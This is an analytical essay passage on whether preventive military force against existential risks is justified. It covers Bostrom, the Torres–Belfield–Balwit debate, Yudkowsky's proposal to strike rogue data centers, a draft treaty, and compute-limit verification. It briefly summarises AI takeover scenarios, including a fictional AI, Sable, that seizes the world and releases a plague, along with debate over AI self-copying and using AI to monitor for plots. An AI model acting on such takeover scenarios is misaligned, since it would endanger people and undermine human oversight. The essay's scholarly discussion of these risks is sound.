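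The example becomes more troubling for Bostrom if the lunatic's chance of success is 90% and no search could find him in time. The only way to remove the threat would then be to kill everyone in Germany, and Bostrom's limits would permit this because they set no maximum on the harm. McMahan's exception for impartial disasters might also permit it.

### Torres on longtermism and violence

Émile P. Torres, an intellectual historian who once spent several months at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, used Häggström's example in a much broader attack on longtermism. This is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time, because future people matter and there could be enormous numbers of them. The philosopher William MacAskill proposed the name only in 2017, but longtermists have drawn heavily on Bostrom's work.

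Torres made the case in a short online book, *Were the Great Tragedies of History "Mere Ripples"?*, and then in two essays in 2021. Torres writes in the book that longtermism has "all the ideological ingredients needed to justify a genocidal catastrophe". In one of the essays, *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (Current Affairs), Torres writes that Bostrom has argued for keeping preemptive violence and a global surveillance system as options for realizing humanity's potential. Torres then asks whether any means would be off limits if the end were a utopia of 10<sup>58</sup> simulated people.

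Torres's essay relies on several passages about how little present disasters matter compared with the future, and doesn't quote Bostrom's passage on force. In the 2002 paper, Bostrom wrote that even the worst catastrophes in history, seen from the perspective of humankind as a whole, were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". In a later paper he called the collapse of global civilization a potentially recoverable setback, "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind".

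The most extreme passage is a 2013 calculation by Bostrom. He supposes a 1% chance that an enormous population, which Torres gives as 10<sup>54</sup> conscious beings, will one day exist. Reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point would then be worth "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives". Torres also quotes a working paper by MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves, who wrote that people evaluating actions can often ignore, at least at first, all the effects in the next 100 or even 1,000 years. Those effects would be little more than tie-breakers.

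Anyone who believed all of this and also thought that states may strike first would have very little reason to hold back. The deaths would seem minor and would matter only in choosing between otherwise equal options, so even the smallest reduction in risk would outweigh them. Torres told the Danish magazine Farsight that true believers could use the ideology to justify extreme measures, but does not accuse particular longtermists of planning violence. Peter Singer, probably the best-known living utilitarian, endorsed a similar worry and credited Torres with it. He wrote that seeing problems through the lens of existential risk can provide a rationale for doing almost anything to improve humanity's odds.

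Torres is right that Bostrom wanted to keep preemptive force available, but Torres's summary omits Bostrom's conditions and combines claims he made separately. Bostrom wrote the passage on force in 2002 and published the calculation in a 2013 paper, where he also warned that leaders might use speculative risks to rationalize aggression. His 2002 argument doesn't depend on future people, since the deaths of everyone alive would be reason enough to act.

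Torres has a better point about the word "potential". Torres wrote that Bostrom endorses preemptive war to ensure that humanity creates a posthuman civilization. Bostrom's definition of existential risk gives this claim some support, although it sounds like a distortion of his example, a machine that would destroy the biosphere. The definition includes any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, even if nobody dies. Torres imagines people who give up advanced technology and live happily in small green communities until the Earth becomes uninhabitable. By Bostrom's definition, this would be an existential catastrophe. His condition for using force refers to existential catastrophe, not extinction, so on a literal reading a coalition could attack a peaceful movement that was about to impose such a life on the whole world. Nothing else in the passage suggests that he wanted this,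 but his wording allows it. He could have avoided the problem by limiting the permission to threats of extinction.

### The replies, and Torres's answer

In *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* (2021), Haydn Belfield, who worked at the Cambridge center that Torres had visited, accepted many of the criticisms of Bostrom but thought that newer versions of longtermism avoid them. Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, for example, appeals to several moral traditions besides utilitarianism. Ord also puts the chance of existential catastrophe this century at one in six. Belfield thought good policies such as arms control might reduce existential risk by 1 to 10%, so longtermists do not need to base their case on reductions of billionths of a percentage point.

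Belfield replied that the German case is a classic objection to every form of consequentialism, the family of views that judge acts by their results. Its defenders usually dispute the hypothetical or point out that rival views must accept the same act when the stakes are high enough. He added that it was odd to accuse longtermists of favoring mass murder when they give such priority to peace and disarmament.

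Belfield also argued that Bostrom worries about the wrong people. Existential risks so far have come largely from state militaries and large companies, and Belfield expected the same of new biotechnology and AI. He used this to argue against watching everyone on Earth, and it is a good argument for that. It also makes the lone lunatic in Germany an unrealistic case. But it makes Bostrom's own case for force more realistic, because Bostrom proposed using force against governments.

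Avital Balwit, then a researcher at the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed, accused Torres of quoting selectively. Bostrom followed the line about a small misstep for mankind by suggesting that perhaps people should simply view both the collapse of civilization and extinction as "unimaginably bad outcomes". He was describing what follows for standard utilitarians when he wrote that reducing existential risk should be priority number one, two, three and four. Balwit says that Bostrom isn't a consequentialist himself.

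She also asked whether longtermism could justify serious harm. She argued that an autocrat could misuse almost any ideology, and that if longtermism seems to recommend something that would damage the long-term future, the person applying it has overlooked something. She noted that longtermists themselves had written papers on the dangers of fanaticism, and that Bostrom was among the first of them to advise against simply following expected value. She considered longtermists unusually careful people, many of whom give regularly to charity or avoid eating animals. She added that Häggström resented the use of his example because he broadly supports longtermism.

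The last two points in her reply are the weakest. Longtermists' kindness is weak evidence of what a defense ministry would do with their arguments, and Häggström's example is still a problem for longtermism even though he supports it. Her observation about selective quotation is much stronger, and it weakens the claim that Bostrom is indifferent to ordinary disasters.

Torres answered that the criticism was aimed at the view Bostrom set out, whatever he privately believed, and that Singer had criticized that view in the same way. Torres argued that the words "unimaginably bad" play almost no part in Bostrom's writing, which relies heavily on the concept of existential risk and the maxipok rule. Balwit had also complained that Torres treated academic papers as direct policy advice. Torres replied that people who study existential risk want to change the world, and that some very powerful people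 listen to them.

Torres clearly wins this last exchange, about the passage on force. Bostrom put the passage among his policy recommendations and wanted the public to consider it in advance, so it can't be defended as a purely philosophical puzzle. A better defense would have been that the German case does not meet the conditions Bostrom set, but neither Belfield nor Balwit relied on it.

Torres also made a philosophical argument using two imagined cases. In the first, Joey hides a nuclear bomb in Manhattan, set to explode in 1,000 years and kill a million people. In the second, Suzy invents something that will prevent a million people from being born in 1,000 years. If all that matters is the total amount of happiness in the world, the two acts are equally bad, so anyone willing to torture Joey to stop him should be willing to torture Suzy. Torres thinks many moral theories would permit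 torturing Joey, given unrealistically perfect knowledge, but that torturing Suzy would be plainly wrong.

Many people will agree about Suzy, but extinction would both kill everyone alive, as Joey's bomb kills its victims, and prevent all later births, as Suzy's invention does. Someone who accepts Torres's distinction can refuse to count unborn people when deciding whether to go to war, but must still count the eight billion people who would die.

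In the forum thread *Were the Great Tragedies of History "Mere Ripples"?*, where Torres announced the book, readers debated what the German case is supposed to prove. One took Torres to be saying that longtermism is dangerous because longtermists would even consider the attack, and objected that consequentialists consider every option, including terrible ones. Another thought the real fear was that longtermists might decide in favor of it, a decision that depends on the numbers.

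### What chance of catastrophe would justify a strike?

A more detailed version of the proportionality test can show how easily the reasoning leads to war. As before, *p* is the chance of catastrophe if nobody strikes and *L* is the loss in a catastrophe. Let *s* be the share of *p* that a strike removes, *C* the strike's certain harm, *e* the chance that it sets off a large war, and *W* the cost of that war. In expected lives, the strike does more good than harm if

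*p* × *s* × *L* > *C* + *e* × *W*,

so the break-even chance of catastrophe is

*p* = (*C* + *e* × *W*) / (*s* × *L*).

Suppose, for illustration, that a strike would halve the risk of catastrophe, would certainly kill 1,000 people, and would have a 5% chance of starting a war that killed 500 million. The expected death toll of the strike is then about 25 million, nearly all of it from the possible war. If only the eight billion people now alive are counted as lost in a catastrophe, the strike's expected lives saved equal its expected deaths when the chance of catastrophe is about 0.6%. If 10<sup>16</sup> future people are counted instead, that threshold falls to five in a billion.

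In the second result, counting future people makes the strike more than a million times easier to justify, which seems to confirm Torres's fear. But that calculation includes only living people in the war's possible harm. A war that killed 500 million people might also end civilization or lead to extinction, so anyone who counts the future people a strike could save also has to count those the war could prevent from existing. The table shows the result if the war has a 1% chance of causing extinction.

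| Whose lives count | Chance that the war causes extinction | Break-even chance of catastrophe |
|---|---:|---:|
| 8 billion living people | 0 | 0.6% |
| 8 billion living people | 1% | 0.7% |
| 10<sup>16</sup> future people | 0 | 0.0000005% |
| 10<sup>16</sup> future people | 1% | 0.1% |

When future people are counted on both sides, their number almost cancels out. If *x* is the chance that the war causes extinction, the break-even point is close to *e* × *x* / *s*, whether there are 10<sup>16</sup> future people or 10<sup>54</sup>. Counting them still makes the strike easier to justify than counting only the living, but by a factor of about seven rather than a million. The frightening result would return only if planners were confident that a war on this scale had less than about one chance in 20 million of ending humanity, and nobody could know that.

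Longtermism therefore permits much less violence than Torres suggests against a country that could start a large war, but it does much less to protect a weak country. If the chance of a large war is 0.1% instead of 5%, the break-even point falls to about one in 8,000 counting only living people, and to one in 50,000 counting future people, even with the 1% chance that the war causes extinction. A government that relied on these calculations would bomb weak countries over very small risks while sparing strong ones. This is the most convincing form of the charge that the reasoning justifies war too easily, and it applies both to longtermists and to people who care only about the living.

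All of these thresholds are far below anything Bostrom could have meant by a high probability, so his text is much more restrictive than the calculation. A critic could fairly ask why someone who accepts the maxipok rule should wait for a high probability when the calculation already favors force at a low one. Bostrom does not give a reason, and it would have to be one that the calculation leaves out.

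The sum treats each death as a harm to be weighed, but many people believe that the innocent have a right not to be killed, which small improvements in the odds cannot override. McMahan's objection to preventive war takes this form, and changing the value of *p* does not answer it.

The calculation also treats *p* as known, but governments can only estimate it, and their estimates can be badly wrong, as they were about Iraq's weapons. Suppose intelligence analysts report a 1% chance of catastrophe, above the 0.6% threshold. If only one such report in ten is right and the other nine programs are harmless, the average risk is 0.1%, and striking all ten does more harm than good. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who study existential risk, argued in 2021 that a small, unrepresentative group should not define and measure such risks for everyone else, an objection that is more serious when the measurement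 could lead to war.

The formula also leaves out alternatives to a strike, since it compares striking only with doing nothing. If negotiation could remove 40% of the risk without loss of life, a strike that removed 50% would add only 10 percentage points, and the break-even chance would rise from 0.6% to about 3%. This is a numerical version of the requirement that war be a last resort, and it explains why an attacker who skips diplomacy can make almost any strike look worthwhile.

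The technology may also have benefits. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from AI, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. The illustrative sum would justify other countries in bombing a program with a third of that risk. Someone who shared his view would see the bombing as an attack on a gamble worth taking. He may be wrong, and the people who would bear the risk haven't agreed to it, but a state that strikes also imposes a risk on people without their consent.

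### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Arguments that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous value resemble the wager of the 17th-century mathematician Blaise Pascal, who held that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven was reason enough to believe in God. In Bostrom's satirical version, "Pascal's Mugging" (2009), a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him with a fantastic reward. Pascal thinks the promise is almost certainly a lie, but the mugger can keep raising the reward until handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. One participant in the forum thread called the German case a mugging of this kind, with the CIA's tiny probability in place of the mugger's promise.

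Judging acts by expected deaths alone can also rule out everyday behavior. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, observes that crossing a street could set off a global catastrophe, much as a driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to start the First World War. He thinks the chance is greater than 10<sup>−30</sup>. With Bostrom's largest estimates of the future population, even a chance of 10<sup>−30</sup> amounts to trillions of expected deaths, so nobody could ever cross a street. For a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone alive, Häggström would give the expected death toll serious weight, but he wouldn't call the risk morally prohibited based on that calculation alone.

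Ignoring any probability below some cutoff would keep a president from attacking Germany over a one-in-a-million chance, but it would also overlook how small risks add up. Häggström notes that if 2% were an acceptable chance of extinction for each new AI model, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after a few dozen releases. Likewise, with the numbers above, each strike has a 0.05% chance of leading to extinction through a wider war, so a policy that led to twenty strikes would carry a chance of about 1%.

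The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that any theory of how to value risky prospects must have at least one of three unattractive features. It may require people to give up any sure benefit for a minute chance of something vastly better, as in the mugging. It may permit people to pass up an arbitrarily large possible gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Or it may rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C. Someone who rejects the attack on Germany because the probability is too small therefore has to accept one of the other two features. This is a reason to be less certain of any such theory, but it gives little support to the attack.

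A more practical response is to doubt that the future is so large. Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> people, spread over a billion years, come to about 10 million lives a year. If humanity has a 0.1% chance each year of dying out from other causes, the expected number of future lives is about 10 billion, not much more than the number of people alive today. Adding them to the living lowers the break-even chance in the example only from 0.6% to about 0.3%, even if the war itself could not cause extinction. Discounting future lives by 0.1% a year gives the same result. According to Bergström, Häggström opposes such discounting in principle but grants that people can't avoid some of it without sacrificing nearly everything for later generations.

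This response fails if the danger is temporary. Bostrom thinks humanity might reach lasting safety after a few perilous centuries, in which case the future could still be enormous. The estimated value of the future therefore depends on a guess about events thousands of years from now, which is a poor basis for deciding whether to go to war.

Häggström still thinks longtermism has a lot going for it, but he now calls it an impractical detour in arguments about AI, which might kill everyone alive within a few years. He puts the current risk well into double-digit percentages. He is writing about what AI companies may impose on the public, not about war. But if the chance of extinction were 10%, halving it would save 400 million living people in expectation, 16 times the expected death toll of the strike in the example. Objections to relying on tiny probabilities or counting unborn people would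 then not apply, and critics would have to show that the estimate was wrong, that bombing would not lower the risk, or that killing innocent people would be wrong even then.

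## The 2023 proposal to bomb rogue data centers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks AI is far more dangerous than Häggström does. In an article for TIME on 29 March 2023, he wrote that if anyone built a superhumanly smart AI under anything like current conditions, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He called for a worldwide halt to the training of large AI systems and wanted governments to enforce it by air strike if necessary.

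Engineers train an AI by adjusting an enormous array of numbers until it performs well, and nobody can read its aims from the numbers. Yudkowsky concluded that nobody knows how to make such a system care about human beings. He argued that a superintelligence that did not care about people would use the atoms in their bodies for something else, and they would be unable to stop it. Engineers usually learn from failed attempts, but he thought the first serious failure here would leave nobody alive to learn from it. He also warned that a laboratory might build an AI this dangerous without realizing it.

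An open letter had just asked AI companies to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Yudkowsky did not sign it because he thought it asked for too little. He noted that AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its 2023 level, and said that making superintelligence safe could easily take half as long.

He therefore wanted the halt to be indefinite and worldwide, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. States would shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone could use to train a system, and lower the cap as algorithms became more efficient. If intelligence agencies found that a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, the signatories should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted them to fear a shooting war less than a breach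 of the halt.

### What kind of attack he meant

Some readers thought Yudkowsky was proposing nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign. He denied this two days later, in a note that now accompanies the text. He wrote that the attack would use conventional weapons and that he still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. But he would support the attack even if the target threatened nuclear retaliation.

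The article never proposes a nuclear first strike, but readers who were alarmed by what it says about nuclear war did not misunderstand it. It says that diplomats should rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing "a full nuclear exchange", which goes further than accepting some risk of one.

In the note, he also explains why he had written so openly about force. If Britain, the United States and China believed that a large cluster in Russia might kill everyone, he argued, they would destroy it even if Russia was certain to retaliate. If Russia thought they were bluffing, the result would be disastrous. In his view, both world wars began because countries had not made clear what they would fight over, so the three countries should announce their position well in advance. He thought this reasoning applied even if they were wrong about the danger.

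Clear threats make that kind of miscalculation less likely, but they also make it harder to back down. A coalition that had promised for years to destroy any forbidden cluster would be under pressure to attack even when the evidence was poor.

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) points out that he never wrote "bombing datacenters" and accuses opponents of inventing the quotation. "Bombing" is a fair word for an air strike, but leaving out "rogue" distorts his proposal, because it makes him seem to want attacks on data centers that are operating legally today.

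### How the proposal compares with Bostrom's

Yudkowsky's proposal resembles Bostrom's 2002 argument, but there is no evidence here that he took the idea from Bostrom. He does not mention Bostrom in the article or in the notes he added to it.

| Feature | Bostrom, 2002 | Yudkowsky, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Assemblers that could make self-copying machines | AI systems trained with large amounts of computing power |
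| Trigger | A state refuses regulation, persuasion has failed, and catastrophe is highly probable | A country outside the agreement builds a large GPU cluster |
| Authority | A powerful state or a coalition | States that have agreed to the halt, including nuclear powers |
| Target | The refusing state, which must accept regulation | The data center |
| Accepted risk of war | Not discussed for nuclear-armed targets | Some risk of a nuclear exchange |

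Bostrom's coalition has to judge in each case how probable the catastrophe is and whether persuasion has failed. Yudkowsky's allies would judge the danger once, when they made the agreement, and afterwards would only have to find out whether a forbidden cluster existed. Intelligence agencies are better at answering that kind of question, although they got one badly wrong in Iraq. But if the allies were mistaken about the general danger, every strike would be a mistake.

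Yudkowsky's rule also treats countries more equally than Bostrom's does. Bostrom's coalition keeps using assemblers within limits, but nobody could train large systems under Yudkowsky's halt. Yudkowsky wrote that if the United States began the halt, China would need to see that the Americans were not seeking an advantage.

A large data center is also easier to find than an assembler laboratory. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, which compares the article with a later proposal for deterrence by sabotage, identifies the key assumption that outsiders can detect some stage of progress and interrupt it in time to prevent superintelligence. That assumption would become less plausible over time, because each reduction in the cap would make smaller clusters illegal, and smaller clusters are easier to hide. Bostrom wanted to hold back assemblers only until defenses were ready, but the halt on AI might have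 to last thirty years or more.

### The book and its draft treaty

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that everyone will die if any group anywhere builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques. They also widened the means of enforcement. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review, quotes them saying that an international coalition should destroy rogue data centers through "cyberattacks or sabotage or conventional airstrikes". They would accept a risk of nuclear war because they think data centers can kill more people than nuclear weapons.

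They expect force would rarely be necessary. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the book's website, they argue that no government that understood the danger would want to build a superintelligence, since its own leaders would die too. A leader might go ahead if he thought superintelligence had a 95% chance of bringing him wealth and power and only a 5% chance of killing everyone. They think an alliance of great powers could probably deter even him. If deterrence failed, they think military force might be required, and that saving humanity would justify limited strikes, or even a war if the other side escalated. They cite the American attack on Iran's nuclear program in June 2025 as a precedent.

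The same website has *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, whose twelfth article covers the use of force. A member could take "Protective Actions" against any state, whether or not that state had signed, if there was credible evidence that the state was developing superintelligence or was about to. Except in urgent cases, the member would first have to try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It could then sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy them by military action.

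The draft contains safeguards that Bostrom's argument lacks. Any action would have to be proportionate as well as necessary. An attacker could not use the danger as a pretext for seizing territory or overthrowing a government, and would have to announce publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop.

The draft's weakest part is its rule for who decides to use force. It would create an agency whose inspectors could make a surprise visit to a suspected site only if a majority of its fifteen-member Executive Council approved. But a member could launch an air strike without any vote, and the council would review the strike only afterwards. The most alarmed member could therefore act alone, the problem Bostrom and his colleagues called the unilateralist's curse. Requiring a majority vote for strikes as well would largely solve it, though it would cause some delay.

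### The risk of nuclear war

The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, another review of the book, says the plan "would stand a huge chance of starting a global thermonuclear war" and that such a war would kill everyone before AI could. The reviewer doubts that the great powers would trust one another to keep such an agreement, or that China would tolerate an American attack on North Korea over AI research.

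Other critics ask what would happen if the roles were reversed. If China threatened to bomb American AI laboratories unless the United States closed them, the American government would almost certainly refuse, because giving in would invite more ultimatums. It might also move its data centers underground and work faster. China would then have to back down or attack a nuclear power.

Yudkowsky replies in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* with a different case, in which North Korea, with around 50 nuclear bombs, steals chips and builds an unmonitored data center. Diplomats would tell its government that the United States and China were terrified and would destroy the data center with conventional weapons unless it was shut down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, since that would end badly for it. Even if there were some risk of this, he thinks the allies should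 not let North Korea break an arrangement that protects all life on Earth.

This is a good answer for North Korea, a small country facing both of the strongest powers at once. It is much less persuasive for Russia, his example in 2023, which could destroy the countries that attacked it. The plan is reasonably safe only if all the great powers join, and then sanctions and a chip cutoff might make an air strike unnecessary.

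The acceptable risk of war depends mainly on how likely the data center is to cause extinction. Suppose a strike would halve that likelihood, and a nuclear war would kill two billion people. If the data center had a 95% chance of killing all eight billion people alive, the strike would on average save more lives than it took, even if nuclear war were certain. At 10%, the allies could accept up to a 20% chance of nuclear war, and at 1%, only 2%.

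The probability in this calculation is the chance that one particular data center would kill everyone if left alone. Someone sure that superintelligence would be fatal might still think a given cluster had only a 2% chance of producing it, which would make the acceptable chance of nuclear war about 4%. Yudkowsky answers that nobody knows where the threshold lies, so the legal limit has to be well below it. That is a good reason for a cautious limit, but it also means that most clusters over the limit would be much less dangerous than the superintelligence he fears.

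### States that never signed

A treaty does not normally bind a country that has not accepted it. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, and its members did not claim that the treaty entitled them to bomb those countries. Yudkowsky conceded this point in his 2023 note, where he called an alliance that would strike outsiders "extraordinary" and offered Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor as a precedent. But Israel did not act under a treaty, and the Security Council condemned the raid, so it does not show that such a strike would be legal.

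Yudkowsky also argued that a plan requiring every country to join voluntarily would be impossible. If he is right, a halt on AI development that wasn't enforced against countries outside the agreement would be useless, because one of them could build the superintelligence that killed everybody. This is a strong practical argument for enforcing the halt against them, but it doesn't establish a legal right to attack.

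The draft treaty cites self-defense under Article 51 of the UN Charter as its legal basis for force and says that the scale and speed of the danger may require states to act preemptively. But even permissive readings of self-defense require a threatened attack, and a company training a commercial product has threatened nobody. The draft addresses intent by defining any unauthorized AI development over the treaty's limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

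Members could agree to that definition among themselves, so that any violator among them would have accepted the limit, as Baruch wanted, but they could not impose it on other states. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, states' obligations under the Charter also override any other treaty they sign, so a group of states cannot exempt itself from the ban on force by treaty. The draft's withdrawal terms raise a similar problem, because a member may leave after a year's notice but can still be attacked if it then pursues superintelligence.

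The authors write that they are not well versed in international law and offer the text only as an illustration. A lawful version would probably need the Security Council to authorize each strike or give the new agency standing authority. Either would require the consent of all five permanent members, whose participation the plan already depends on. The legal objection is therefore strongest against a coalition that leaves out a great power, which is also the kind most likely to cause a nuclear war.

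### State force and private violence

Yudkowsky's critics also worry that individuals will take it upon themselves to attack AI companies. He addressed this worry the day after the article appeared by distinguishing lawful from unlawful force. He wrote that all laws ultimately rest on force, because people who defy them go to jail, and he thought it more honest to say so than to hide that a treaty could require force too. But supporting a law, he argued, does not mean inviting private citizens to shoot those who break it.

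On 10 April 2026 a man threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. According to federal charges reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the attacker, aged 20, then tried to set fire to the company's headquarters. Nobody was hurt. A few days earlier, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, someone fired 13 rounds at the home of an Indianapolis city councilor who supported a data center project, and left a note reading "no data centers".

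The man accused of attacking Altman's home was probably thinking about extinction, according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction* (2026), though nothing in the note suggests that the gunman was. About two years earlier, the accused man had joined the public chat server of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development. He posted 34 messages there, according to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026). PauseAI says none explicitly called for violence, though moderators flagged one as ambiguous. The group condemns all violence and intimidation in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026). The head of the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the 2023 open letter, called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against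 Sam Altman's home* (2026).

Yudkowsky responded in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, where he argues that private violence could not prevent extinction. If the head of Google DeepMind tried to close the company, its owners would replace him. If a government ruined one AI company, the others would buy its share of the chips. Stopping 5% of AI research would not save 5% of humanity, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. In his view, only a worldwide ban could work, and no individual can impose one.

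He adds that people can tolerate state force when they can predict and avoid it. People who pay their taxes know that nobody will shoot them for not paying, but they cannot plan around strangers who attack anyone they consider dangerous.

In a comment on the essay, one reader objected that the man who threw the firebomb may have thought Altman was driving the race and that removing him would gain time. Yudkowsky's point that others would replace Altman answers this objection. The point would be less convincing if AI depended on one factory or one irreplaceable scientist, so ineffectiveness should not be anyone's only reason for rejecting violence. His argument also counts against isolated strikes by governments. If one country bombed a rival's data center while everyone else kept training, humanity would gain little time.

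The distinction between a state and a vigilante is sound, and most people accept it in daily life. But an air strike on a country outside the treaty would be unlawful under existing international law, even if it were predictable and avoidable. That law would have to change before Yudkowsky could call such force lawful in the way that police force is.

Reason's reviewer thinks the book's rhetoric "risks inviting acts of terrorism" and notes that the book warns against violence only in a two-sentence footnote. A longer warning would have been wise. Still, the belief that AI may kill everyone could drive a desperate person to violence even if nobody had written about air strikes. That risk doesn't affect whether the belief is true, but it is a reason for people who hold the belief to condemn violence loudly, as Yudkowsky and the campaign groups did.

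### Doubts about the premise, and the response from governments

Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, makes the most careful of these criticisms. He thinks the book does not settle how hard it is to give an AI the aims its makers want, whether a hostile AI would defeat humanity, or what would happen before anyone built one. Yudkowsky once told a *New York Times* columnist that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI, and Kraus considers such confidence premature.

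Much of the disagreement is over whether weaker AI systems can help make stronger ones safe. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI able to solve the problem would already be too dangerous to trust, and that methods tested on weak systems may fail on the first one strong enough to kill everybody. Kraus replies that they assume a sharp break between weak systems and dangerous ones, and that if capabilities grow gradually, researchers could use each generation to help check the next. He also thinks that other AI systems could watch for signs of a plot, and that better security could stop an AI from copying itself or getting into a biology laboratory.

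The book tells a story in which an AI called Sable takes over the world. Kraus finds it unrealistic that Sable's makers do no real safety testing, that the world has no meaningful AI regulations, and that nobody suspects an AI of starting the plague Sable releases. Reason's argument that language models only predict text and cannot act is much less convincing now that companies train them to carry out long tasks on their own.

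The philosopher William MacAskill also criticized the book. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defends it by arguing that it is hard to be more than 90% sure that racing to build superintelligence will turn out well, which leaves at least a 10% chance of ruin. MacAskill answered that the book's claim was much stronger than that. He knew of nobody who believed both that the risk was 10% and that a global moratorium was the only viable way to reduce it.

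Both have a point. A 10% chance of extinction would justify drastic precautions, perhaps including a halt. But it would justify much less risk of nuclear war than a 95% chance would, and it would leave more reason to try other ways of reducing the danger first.

Asterisk's *More Was Possible* points out that roughly the first two thirds of the book repeats a case that people made on blogs and mailing lists, mostly between 2005 and 2008, before interest in AI safety became much more widespread. Transformer's *Book Review* calls the book's remedies "draconian", partly because an international authority would monitor every cluster of more than eight of the best 2024 chips, but finds them understandable given what the authors believe.

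No government has adopted the plan, and Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that he did not expect any to. A reporter raised the TIME article at a White House press briefing soon after it appeared. Yudkowsky seems to have had more influence on a less violent measure. By his account in the 2026 essay, politicians consulted him about a proposed national ban on new data centers, and he told them that a superintelligence could kill people just as easily from a data center abroad. They later added a provision to stop GPU exports to countries that had not passed similar regulations.

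## Limits on computing power and how they would be enforced

A worldwide halt on AI development would work only if governments could find the machines that do the training. They would have a better chance of finding these than of finding Bostrom's assemblers, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips, which few companies can make. AI know-how, however, spreads easily. Egan (2025) notes in *Global Compute and National Security* that the Chinese company DeepSeek roughly matched an OpenAI model just over four months after the OpenAI model's release.

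Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, list the bottlenecks in AI chip production. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore record nearly every new AI chip. A factory for such chips would currently be too large and complex to build in secret.

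Large clusters of chips are easy to spot. Their size is usually measured in H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. A site that size needs heavy power equipment and extensive cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph.

### The draft agreement of November 2025

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who work on governance at MIRI, present the most detailed plan for using these facts in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Their text resembles the draft treaty published with Yudkowsky and Soares's book, but gives the decisions to different people.

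The draft measures training in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations a computer performs during a training run. It sets these limits:

- **Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP:** nobody may train a model.
- **Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP:** American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run in writing, and developers may use only techniques on an approved list.
- **Below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP:** developers need no approval.
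- **Further training of older models:** nobody may use more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to modify a model that existed before the agreement.
- **Chips:** any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared and monitored site.

The main limit is about a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, a leading model when it appeared, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it by the middle of 2025. Scher and colleagues chose such a low limit because nobody can predict how much training would make a model dangerous, and because better algorithms will get more out of the same computation. Three other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training only above 10<sup>25</sup> or 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. The draft would let people keep running existing models, so they would mainly give up better ones.

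An Executive Council would govern the agreement. It would start with two members, the United States and China, and could act only if both agreed. Under the Council, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips, monitor training and propose changes to the limits. The body's director could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Each country would also run its own verification effort and receive everything the technical body learned.

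Other countries could join and request inspections, but they would have no vote unless the Council admitted them. This rule openly reflects which countries have the chips. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the arrangement to a defensive military coalition of former rivals facing an urgent common threat, and considers the usual comparison with nonproliferation treaties inadequate.

### Registering chips and watching declared sites

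Enforcement would begin with a register of chip clusters. Within 120 days, each member would have to find every cluster above the 16-chip limit and report its location, its chips and how they are connected. Members would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Sales records would help authorities check whether owners had declared everything.

Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared site, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Scher and colleagues note two complications. China is developing its own chip supply chain, so controlling TSMC and its suppliers would not be enough without Chinese cooperation. China would also find it awkward to accept Taiwan as a member because of Taiwan's status, but Taiwan already admits international nuclear inspectors without belonging to the nonproliferation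 treaty, and a similar arrangement might work for chips.

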